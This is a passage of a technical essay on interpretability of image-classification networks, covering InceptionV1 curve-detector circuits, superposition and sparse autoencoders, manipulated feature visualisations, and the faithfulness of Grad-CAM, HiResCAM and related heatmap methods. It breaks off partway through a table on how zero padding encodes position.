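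### Ten channels that detect curves

The team chose curve detectors as its main test case because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubt. The best-studied are ten channels in mixed3b, the fifth of twelve layers if each Inception module counts as one. Each channel responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and the orientations are spread around the full circle.

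Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these channels detect curves. The first is that images optimised to activate the channels show curves, even when the optimisation rewards variety.

Photographs gave a more complicated result. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, by whether they contained a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve in a very different orientation or no curve. The images with the strongest activations almost always contained the expected curve. But the channel he studied was active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the team weighted each case by its activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's total output. The team attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, since some images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That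 may be right, but the channel's weak activations are still less well explained than its strong ones. Network Dissection has a similar limitation, because it uses only the top 0.5% of activations.

Drawings allowed the team to change one property at a time. Simple curves raised a curve detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing their colour or brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

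The team also tested the curve detectors by rotating a photograph that activated one of them. As that detector's response faded, the detector for the next orientation became active. This is good evidence that the channels form a family, since ten unrelated detectors would be unlikely to activate in sequence.

The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights. They concern how earlier layers produce the curve detectors, how later layers use them, and whether a person can write similar weights by hand.

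### From weights to an algorithm

Convolution makes the weights far easier to read. In this part of InceptionV1, a 5×5 grid of weights connects one channel to another. Because of weight sharing, understanding these 25 numbers at one position is enough to understand them everywhere except at the borders. Neighbouring weights also correspond to neighbouring positions, so the grid can be read as a picture of where an earlier pattern raises or lowers the later channel's activation.

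A made-up detector for arches (∩) shows how such a grid can encode a shape. It has a 3×3 window and takes input from three earlier channels, which detect short rising, flat and falling strokes. Weights not listed are zero.

| Earlier channel | Left column | Top centre | Bottom centre | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising stroke (/) | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat stroke (–) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
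| Falling stroke (\\) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

An arch has a rising stroke on the left, a flat one at the top and a falling one on the right, so it scores 3. A cup (∪) has the opposite arrangement and scores −3, which ReLU turns into 0. A straight diagonal line rises on both sides, so its contributions cancel. A flat line along the top matches only part of an arch and scores 1, so the detector responds weakly to it.

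InceptionV1's curve detectors combine smaller curve detectors and line detectors from the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found that the weights from a small curve detector to a larger one in the same orientation are positive along the path of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The larger detector therefore responds when small curves line up along the larger curve. If the small detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the path are negative.

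The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the larger detector. InceptionV1 learned separate filters for the different orientations, and these filters are approximately rotated copies of each other. Weight sharing doesn't enforce this, because it covers shifts but not rotations.

The network doesn't store the 5×5 grids in this form, because an Inception module applies 1×1 filters before the larger ones. If $B_{m,c}$ is the weight from input channel $c$ to intermediate channel $m$, and $K_{o,m,a,b}$ is the later filter, the team calculates

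$$W_{o,c,a,b} = \sum_m K_{o,m,a,b}\,B_{m,c}$$

and reads $W$. This skips the intermediate channels, which are often hard to interpret, but it also ignores the ReLU between the two steps.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where a similar shortcut across layers is misleading. InceptionV1 has channels that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors in the next layer combine these channels in both directions, fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine. Multiplying the weights through both layers makes the two directions cancel, so fine texture appears to have no effect on the boundary detector, although it has a strong effect in each direction separately.

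Another problem is that the team usually examined the largest weights, while each channel also has a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the computation these small weights account for.

Rebuilding the detectors tested whether the explanation was at least sufficient. Olah describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, using the team's account of how lines and small curves combine. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the result with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that the hand-written detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is probably the strongest evidence for the explanation, because a vague or badly mistaken account would not have produced working weights. It doesn't rule out that the learned channels also do other things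 on photographs, where the small weights may matter more.

Circuits in later layers span more steps. Olah and colleagues traced one through four layers, where separate sets of channels detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and inhibit each other. A later channel responds to both. A simpler network could have ignored direction and responded to any jumble of eyes, snout and fur. The weights also encode layout, so a channel for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side.

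### One channel with several meanings

Reading circuits channel by channel assumes that each channel has one meaning, but many channels in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One channel responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies, with no visible feature in common.

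Such channels make circuits much harder to read. If a channel with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can read them separately.

A circuit for cars suggests how this arises. One channel in a middle layer specifically detects cars, from windows at the top of its input region and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call it superposition when a layer stores a feature across many channels that also have other uses.

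Two channels are enough to show how it could work. Suppose that channel $A$ is 1 for long-haired dogs, channel $B$ is 1 for short-haired dogs, and both are 1 for cars. The next layer can recover all three from two numbers:

$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \quad \text{long-haired} = \text{ReLU}(A - B), \quad \text{short-haired} = \text{ReLU}(B - A)$$

A long-haired dog produces 0 for car and 1 for long-haired dog, while a car produces 1 for car and 0 for both kinds of dog. The method fails if both kinds of dog appear at the same position, because the result is then the same as for a car. Superposition therefore saves channels as long as the features that share them rarely occur together.

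This also suggests why the confusion might be a worthwhile tradeoff. A layer with $n$ channels has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A layer could therefore represent many more features than it has channels, though those features would interfere with each other somewhat.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

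If features are directions and not channels, the task is to find the directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which other researchers had already applied to language models. An SAE takes the vector $x$ of all channel activations at one position and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

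In its usual form, with the scaling that Gorton adopted, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ ensures that the penalty can't be reduced just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

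In the example with cars and dogs, the SAE could represent a car, $(1, 1)$, as a long-haired dog plus a short-haired dog, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also learn a separate direction for cars. Since $(1, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty would then be about $1.4\lambda$. This is lower, so training favours a separate car feature if cars are common enough.

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as channels. Because convolution applies the same weights at every position, one SAE can be used across a whole layer. She sampled ten positions per ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations, since most positions show background and activate few channels strongly. In the two deepest of these layers, she used only one branch of each module.

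The curve detectors that the Circuits team found did not cover certain orientations. Using an SAE, Gorton found features that closely matched the known detectors, and others that responded to curves in the missing orientations. She used the same kind of drawn curves as the original team, so the results are directly comparable. The channels apparently represented these curves jointly, so someone examining one channel at a time would have missed the additional detectors.

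Other channels separated into simpler parts. One that responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a detector for the edges of fur. Another responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a higher $\lambda$. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the single-curve features rose.

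That result supports her suspicion, but it also makes the list of features depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count, so it doesn't establish what share of the polysemantic channels an SAE can separate. A better list of features also isn't a circuit, since someone still has to work out how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

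Her work also gives a reason to be cautious about studying filters alone. A popular copy of InceptionV1 for another software library had a slightly different local response normalisation step from the original, and according to Gorton this changed the network's behaviour significantly.

### Whether optimised images can mislead

The Circuits team used optimised images much as a programmer uses variable names, to remember what each channel does. A misleading image could therefore cause them to misread every circuit that includes the channel. Early evidence suggested that the images are less informative than they look. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes experiments in which people predicted how covering part of an image would affect a unit. Optimised images helped them only slightly more than no images did, and about as much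 as photographs from the dataset.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They took a unit $F$ in the last layer of InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image made by optimisation. With a large constant $k$, the circuit has the form

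$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big), \qquad A = \text{ReLU}(B + C)$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and the optimisation produces a donut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. Its task is easy because optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the trick to all units in the last layer, the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

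They also devised a version without a classifier for a 50-layer ResNet. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The team added filters with a bias so negative that they are inactive on photographs and activate only at these extreme levels. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same optimised image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

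Few networks have been manipulated by an adversary, so it matters more whether visualisations mislead in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues visualised the class units of an unmodified InceptionV1, fed the images back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. An optimised image of a cat therefore activated the cat unit even though its activations in the earlier layers were little more similar to those for real cats than to those for aeroplanes.

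This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the image of a class unit to explain how the network recognises that class. It matters less for the work on curves, because the test covered only units in the last layer. Curve detectors are much closer to the input, and the team also tested them on photographs and drawings and studied their weights. The criticism applies more to the many channels that the team examined only briefly, mainly through optimised images and a few photographs.

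Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points, which is all an ideal visualisation could supply, gives little information about the rest of it. For example, $x$ and $x^{100}$ both rise from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.9$ the first equals 0.9 and the second about 0.00003. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only these extremes can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between them. The proof concerns guarantees, so visualisations may still be useful in typical cases, and it does not cover an analysis that also reads the weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

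An auditor could notice the parts added to a network in the manipulation experiments. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) avoided adding parts in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. They retrained a network's existing weights so that feature visualization produced a chosen image, with little change to the network's ordinary behaviour. They also proposed a defence.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to improve the images by matching the activations of real images instead of maximising a channel's activation. They collect real image patches that activate the channel and record the distribution of activations in several earlier layers. Then they sort these values, sort the corresponding values for the artificial image, and adjust its pixels until the two lists match. An image that repeats the same dog's eye fifty times would have too many high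 values and match badly. Participants in their user studies found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including for vision transformers.

The method addresses the mismatch in intermediate layers fairly directly, but it loses some of the independence from photographs that made optimisation attractive. If a channel for beaks is usually active in pictures with grass, the reference patches will contain grass too. Görgün and colleagues reduce this effect by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the channel, so the image depends on how good that estimate is.

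### How far the explanation reaches

In his 2020 talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 channels, so at least 1,900 of the 3,000 must be in later layers. The depth of understanding varied widely. The team spent months on the curve detectors, after expecting to spend a week, but only a few minutes on many other channels. They also sorted the early channels into families, some of which they described as categories of convenience.

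The evidence for universality is even weaker. Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves and for changes from fine to smooth texture in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns features in early layers. Showing that the circuits are universal would also require comparing the weights between those features across networks.

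The most detailed explanations stop at mixed3b, which is followed by seven more layers and the head. The circuits for dog heads and cars go further, but they cover only a few channels in those later layers. The clearest link to the class scores comes from an experiment in Olah's talk, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This shows that the detector affects the classification, but not how the remaining layers turn its output into a score. Those layers include the last convolutional ones, whose weights form horizontal bands instead of the curves and wheels seen in earlier circuits.

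## Grad-CAM on a masked VGG network: heatmaps that ignore how later layers use position

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which overlays a photograph with a map of how much each region contributes to a class score. CAM works only on networks where the step from the last feature maps to the class scores is simple enough to write out exactly. Its best-known successor, Grad-CAM, works with many more kinds of network, but it can highlight parts of an image that had no influence on the prediction.

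### Dividing a class score among positions

CAM requires a head that consists of global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

$$s_c = \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

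Swapping the two sums leaves the score unchanged but divides it among the positions. The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, so each cell shows exactly how much that position added or subtracted. The map becomes a heatmap when enlarged to the size of the photograph. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

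CAM requires average pooling before the final classification layer, which AlexNet and VGG lack, so Zhou and colleagues replaced their fully connected layers and retrained them. Top-1 error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error to 44.9%. GoogLeNet already used average pooling, but the team removed some of its later layers to get 14×14 maps instead of 7×7, and its error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%.

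The maps were good enough to locate objects. The team drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of a map's maximum. With some further rules for choosing boxes, the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1%, without training on any boxes. Among networks that did train on boxes, an AlexNet had an error of 34.2% and a GoogLeNet had 26.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also had a broader reason for changing the head. They wrote that earlier studies, which examined only the convolutional layers and ignored the fully connected ones, were "painting an incomplete picture". Their own solution was to remove most of what those studies had ignored. (A different head can also change which filters the network learns, which is a separate matter.)

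### Averaged gradients for other heads

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted similar maps without retraining the network. A network with several fully connected layers has no single weight $w^c_k$ that links a channel to a class, so they used a gradient instead. The gradient $\partial s_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the value at one position of one feature map increases slightly. Grad-CAM averages it over all positions and uses the result as the channel's coefficient:

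$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values, which probably belong to other classes. Software then usually rescales the map so that its highest value is 1. Since the method needs only a gradient, it also works for networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

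CAM has to use the last convolutional layer because its derivation needs feature maps that go straight into the pooling step. Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one as the best compromise, because earlier layers have features that are less specific to a class and the fully connected layers after it have no spatial grid. When they applied Grad-CAM to earlier layers of a ResNet, the maps distinguished less well between classes.

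Grad-CAM has helped find real faults. Its developers trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps concentrated on faces and hairstyles, and the training set turned out to have men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. After the developers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

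The paper's direct test of faithfulness gave less impressive results. The team covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared those changes with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM did better than most of the methods they compared it with, but its correlation was still weak.

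Another experiment shows how easy the maps are to misread. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a dog and a cat, almost invisibly, so that the VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat, which the team counted as robustness. But these maps don't explain why the network chose "airliner", and a map rescaled to its own maximum doesn't show how weak the evidence for its class was.

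### A head that uses only the top row

The averaging step is where Grad-CAM can go wrong. Suppose that the last convolutional layer has one channel with a 2×2 feature map, and that the head adds up the top row and ignores the bottom row:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 = 1$$

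The average gradient is 2/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by 0.5, so it gives the top-left cell 0.5 and the bottom-right cell 2.0. The strongest highlight is on a cell the head never uses. If the bottom-right value were 400 instead of 4, the score would still be 1, but the highlight would grow to 200.

HiResCAM leaves out the averaging. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own gradient and then add up the channels:

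$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives 1 for the top-left cell and 0 for the bottom-right one. If the head is a single linear layer, with or without pooling, the cells of $H_c$ add up to the class score minus the bias, so the map shows each cell's exact contribution. This isn't guaranteed with several fully connected layers (VGG and AlexNet have three), because the gradient describes only small changes around the current image.

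Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on a ResNet and a DenseNet from which they had removed the average pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes, while HiResCAM's matched them exactly, as the proof guarantees. Yet Grad-CAM's inaccurate maps looked better. On the ResNet, they overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (an average intersection over union of 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM), and for most classes crowd workers more often judged them to be focused on the object.

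This is a good argument against judging heatmaps by how well they cover the object. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a correct map has to highlight the tracks. In chest scans, Grad-CAM could also make the opposite error and highlight areas outside the relevant organ. For two lung abnormalities, it highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### A network with a hidden strip

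Real networks rarely have a region that is known to be irrelevant, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built one that does in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They removed the last pooling layer from a network similar to VGG-16, which left 256 feature maps of 14×14 before the first fully connected layer. They fixed all of that layer's weights from the bottom nine rows of each map at zero and trained the rest on ImageNet.

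The remaining five rows still depend on much of the picture, because each cell has a large receptive field. Tracing these fields back to the input shows that a strip 54 pixels high at the bottom, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network was still a reasonable classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the mask.

The team made two test sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip. The first set joins parts of two ImageNet photographs, and the second consists of generated pictures of animals stacked on top of each other. For every heatmap $\Lambda$, they measured how much of it lay in the strip:

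$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

The correct value is zero. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM still highlight the strip, even though they don't use gradients. Score-CAM calculates a channel's coefficient by running the network on masked images, and Ablation-CAM does so by running it with the channel removed. The fault therefore lies less in gradients than in using one coefficient for a whole feature map, which all the methods except HiResCAM do.

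Each percentage is the square root of the strip's share of the heatmap's squared values. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, so EigenCAM does no better than a uniform heatmap. A score of 22.7% means that the strip holds only about 5% of the squared values, so Grad-CAM's error is real but moderate on average. The error varied a lot between images (standard deviation 13.4 points).

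The test images are also close to a worst case, since the animal in the strip activates the same channels as the one above it. But the measure is lenient in that it counts only the bottom 54 pixels, although the head ignores nine of the 14 rows of cells.

HiResCAM's map is zero in all nine ignored rows, which leaves 61% of the image blank after enlargement. The network cannot use 24% of the image, but the other 37% left blank can still affect the prediction through the receptive fields of the upper cells. HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells the head used. The error comes from enlarging the grid and treating each cell as the patch of image beneath it, which all these methods do.

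Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result about untrained networks. They consider one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, max pooling, and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the pooled maps. All other weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,[G(i,j)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

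where $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature maps before and after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of image under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the ignored half.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because with random weights the sum inside Grad-CAM's ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative sums to zero is bound to leave a positive average. The theorem confirms that Grad-CAM has no mechanism for excluding positions that later layers ignore, but the trained network is better evidence that this matters in practice.

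### When the three methods agree

The masked network has a head that treats positions differently, and many modern networks don't. If the head starts with global average pooling and continues with one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position:

$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Averaging equal gradients doesn't change them, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both produce the class activation map divided by $Z$, apart from Grad-CAM's final ReLU. With average pooling and a weight of 1, the same 2×2 map now gives a score of 5/4, and all three methods give the bottom-right cell four times as much as the top-left one. This time they are right, because the head uses the 4. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among the networks with such a head. The masked VGG experiment is therefore not a reason to avoid Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer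 of an ordinary ResNet. In earlier layers the gradient can vary with position, and the methods can disagree again.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree for any head that begins with global average pooling, even if several layers follow it, because pooling alone makes the gradient uniform. This probably explains why *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports a "striking" similarity between the two methods' maps. Its classifier uses MobileNetV2, which normally ends in average pooling.

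Even when a class activation map divides the class score exactly, the softmax probabilities don't fully determine what the map shows. Adding the same number $u_k$ to channel $k$'s weight for every class changes all class scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same, but every map changes. Only the difference between the maps of two classes is unaffected. Finer-CAM, which *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews, looks for such differences by comparing a class with its closest alternatives.

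### What the randomisation checks test

Grad-CAM's reputation for reliability owes a good deal to Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noticed that the heatmaps of some attribution methods look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. They proposed two checks:

- The weight check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned.
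- The label check trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. A heatmap that looks the same for both networks cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

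Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, one measure of image similarity stayed about as high for it as for the two methods that failed. Perhaps smooth, coarse maps score high on that measure regardless of what they highlight.

The checks can reveal that a heatmap doesn't depend on the weights, but not whether the method uses them correctly. A method that used the weights only as a seed for random noise would pass the weight check. Grad-CAM passes because new weights change how it mixes the channels, but it can still highlight cells the head doesn't use. The ImageNet check also used Inception v3, which ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. On that architecture, Grad-CAM is equivalent to CAM and the position error cannot occur. Adebayo and colleagues described the checks only as a first step before using a method.

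Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested Guided Backpropagation on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The method passed because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so its original failure depended partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

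### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Most recent heatmap evaluations change the image rather than the network. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their importance on the heatmap and records how fast the class probability falls. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels back in the same order. The usual score is the area under the probability curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

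*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports such tests on 200 images. Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.081 and an insertion score of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for a random order. Grad-CAM++, a variant that adjusts the coefficients with higher derivatives, drew tighter maps around the fingers but was less faithful on both tests, with scores of 0.110 and 0.774. The paper's explanation is that the network also used the rest of the hand.

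The margin over chance depends heavily on the network and the task. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a small convolutional network for recognising plant diseases. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, while a random order reached 0.902. The highlighted region may be enough to support the decision, as the paper concludes, but a random selection of pixels was nearly as good, presumably because signs of disease are spread over the whole leaf.

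Deletion tests can also mislead. An image with holes looks unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because the input is strange and not because important evidence is missing. ROAR, which *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) mentions, addresses this by retraining on the damaged images, but it then measures a different network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) discusses another problem, which is that a masked image may produce the same output through different internal pathways. Testing has often been weaker still in segmentation. According to the 2026 paper, two earlier extensions of Grad-CAM relied on visual comparison alone.

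Methods that trace the score back to individual pixels don't depend on the coarse final grid. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tested several of them on a 50-layer ResNet, layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient. This method redistributes the class score backwards, one layer at a time. Its strongest point fell on the object in 83% of cases, compared with 74% for the gradient, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. It also did better when the evaluation changed pixels in order of importance, which is useful support, since hitting the object alone would not establish faithfulness. (Vision transformers need different attribution methods, partly because their head usually reads a single class token.)

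Inventors of new CAM variants usually test them themselves, and the results can be hard to interpret. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports a better deletion score than its competitors on a 50-layer ResNet for chest images, 0.558 against 0.587 for Grad-CAM++. It also criticises all the competing methods for highlighting an area near the spine in one image, but attributes the highlighting to the network's bias toward high-contrast edges. If that is right, the flaw is in the network, and the maps may have shown it accurately.

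In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) look for the smallest part of an image that preserves both the prediction and the activations inside the network. For a photograph with several zucchinis, their method kept one, and the network's confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.89. Grad-CAM highlighted an area covering two. The comparison uses only a few such examples, and the settings differ between images, so it can't establish which method is generally better. The two zucchini maps also don't contradict each other, since one zucchini can be enough for the prediction even if the network used both.

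## Experiments on the parts outside the convolutional filters

In the masked VGG network, weights after the last convolutional layer determined which cells of the feature maps could affect the prediction. Other parts of a network also change what its filters do, and researchers have measured this influence by removing a part, freezing it at random values, or training only that part.

### Horizontal bands in the last layer

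The head seems partly responsible for the bands in the filters of InceptionV1's last convolutional layers. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Michael Petrov, Chelsea Voss and colleagues took all the weights that connect a channel to the previous layer, compressed them into three factors, and displayed these as red, green and blue. In the last convolutional layers of InceptionV1, a 50-layer ResNet and VGG-19, many channels showed the same horizontal stripes, which the team at first took for a bug. AlexNet's last convolutional layer doesn't have them.

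In a filter with horizontal stripes, the weights change from top to bottom but hardly from left to right. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the network learns these filters to preserve vertical position before pooling discards it. For example, suppose a feature map has three rows, one column, and one channel each for sky and grass. For a landscape, the rows contain sky, nothing and grass from top to bottom, and turning the image upside down reverses that order. Average pooling gives ⅓ for both channels either way, so the head cannot tell the two images apart.

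We can now add a filter three rows high, with a weight of 1 for sky in its top row, a weight of 1 for grass in its bottom row and a bias of −1. After the ReLU, it outputs 1 in the middle of the upright landscape and 0 everywhere in the inverted one. Its average output is ⅓ for the upright landscape and 0 for the inverted one, so the head can now use the order of sky and grass.

The team tested the idea on a simple network with six groups of convolutional layers, global average pooling and one fully connected layer.

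| Change to the network or data | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal bands |
| All images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical bands |
| No average pooling before the head | No bands |
| Averaging along each row only | No bands, but clear ones in an earlier layer |

The rotation shows that the bands come from the photographs, where up and down differ more than left and right. Removing the pooling supports the proposed cause, but it also gave the fully connected layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit. The last result surprised the team because averaging along rows leaves vertical position available to the head, so bands should have been less necessary in the earlier layer.

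Petrov and colleagues then retrained the three well-known networks. Rotating the images turned the bands in all three, but removing the pooling eliminated the bands only in InceptionV1 and the ResNet. VGG-19's design also fits the explanation poorly. Its standard head, like AlexNet's, has max pooling followed by a fully connected layer with separate weights for each position, so it can use vertical position without bands. The explanation is therefore well supported for networks with global average pooling but incomplete for VGG.

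### Position from the border

Zero padding gives a convolutional network another way to encode position. Suppose every pixel in a row of seven equals 1 and each layer adds up three neighbouring values, with one zero of padding at each end.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
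| After layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

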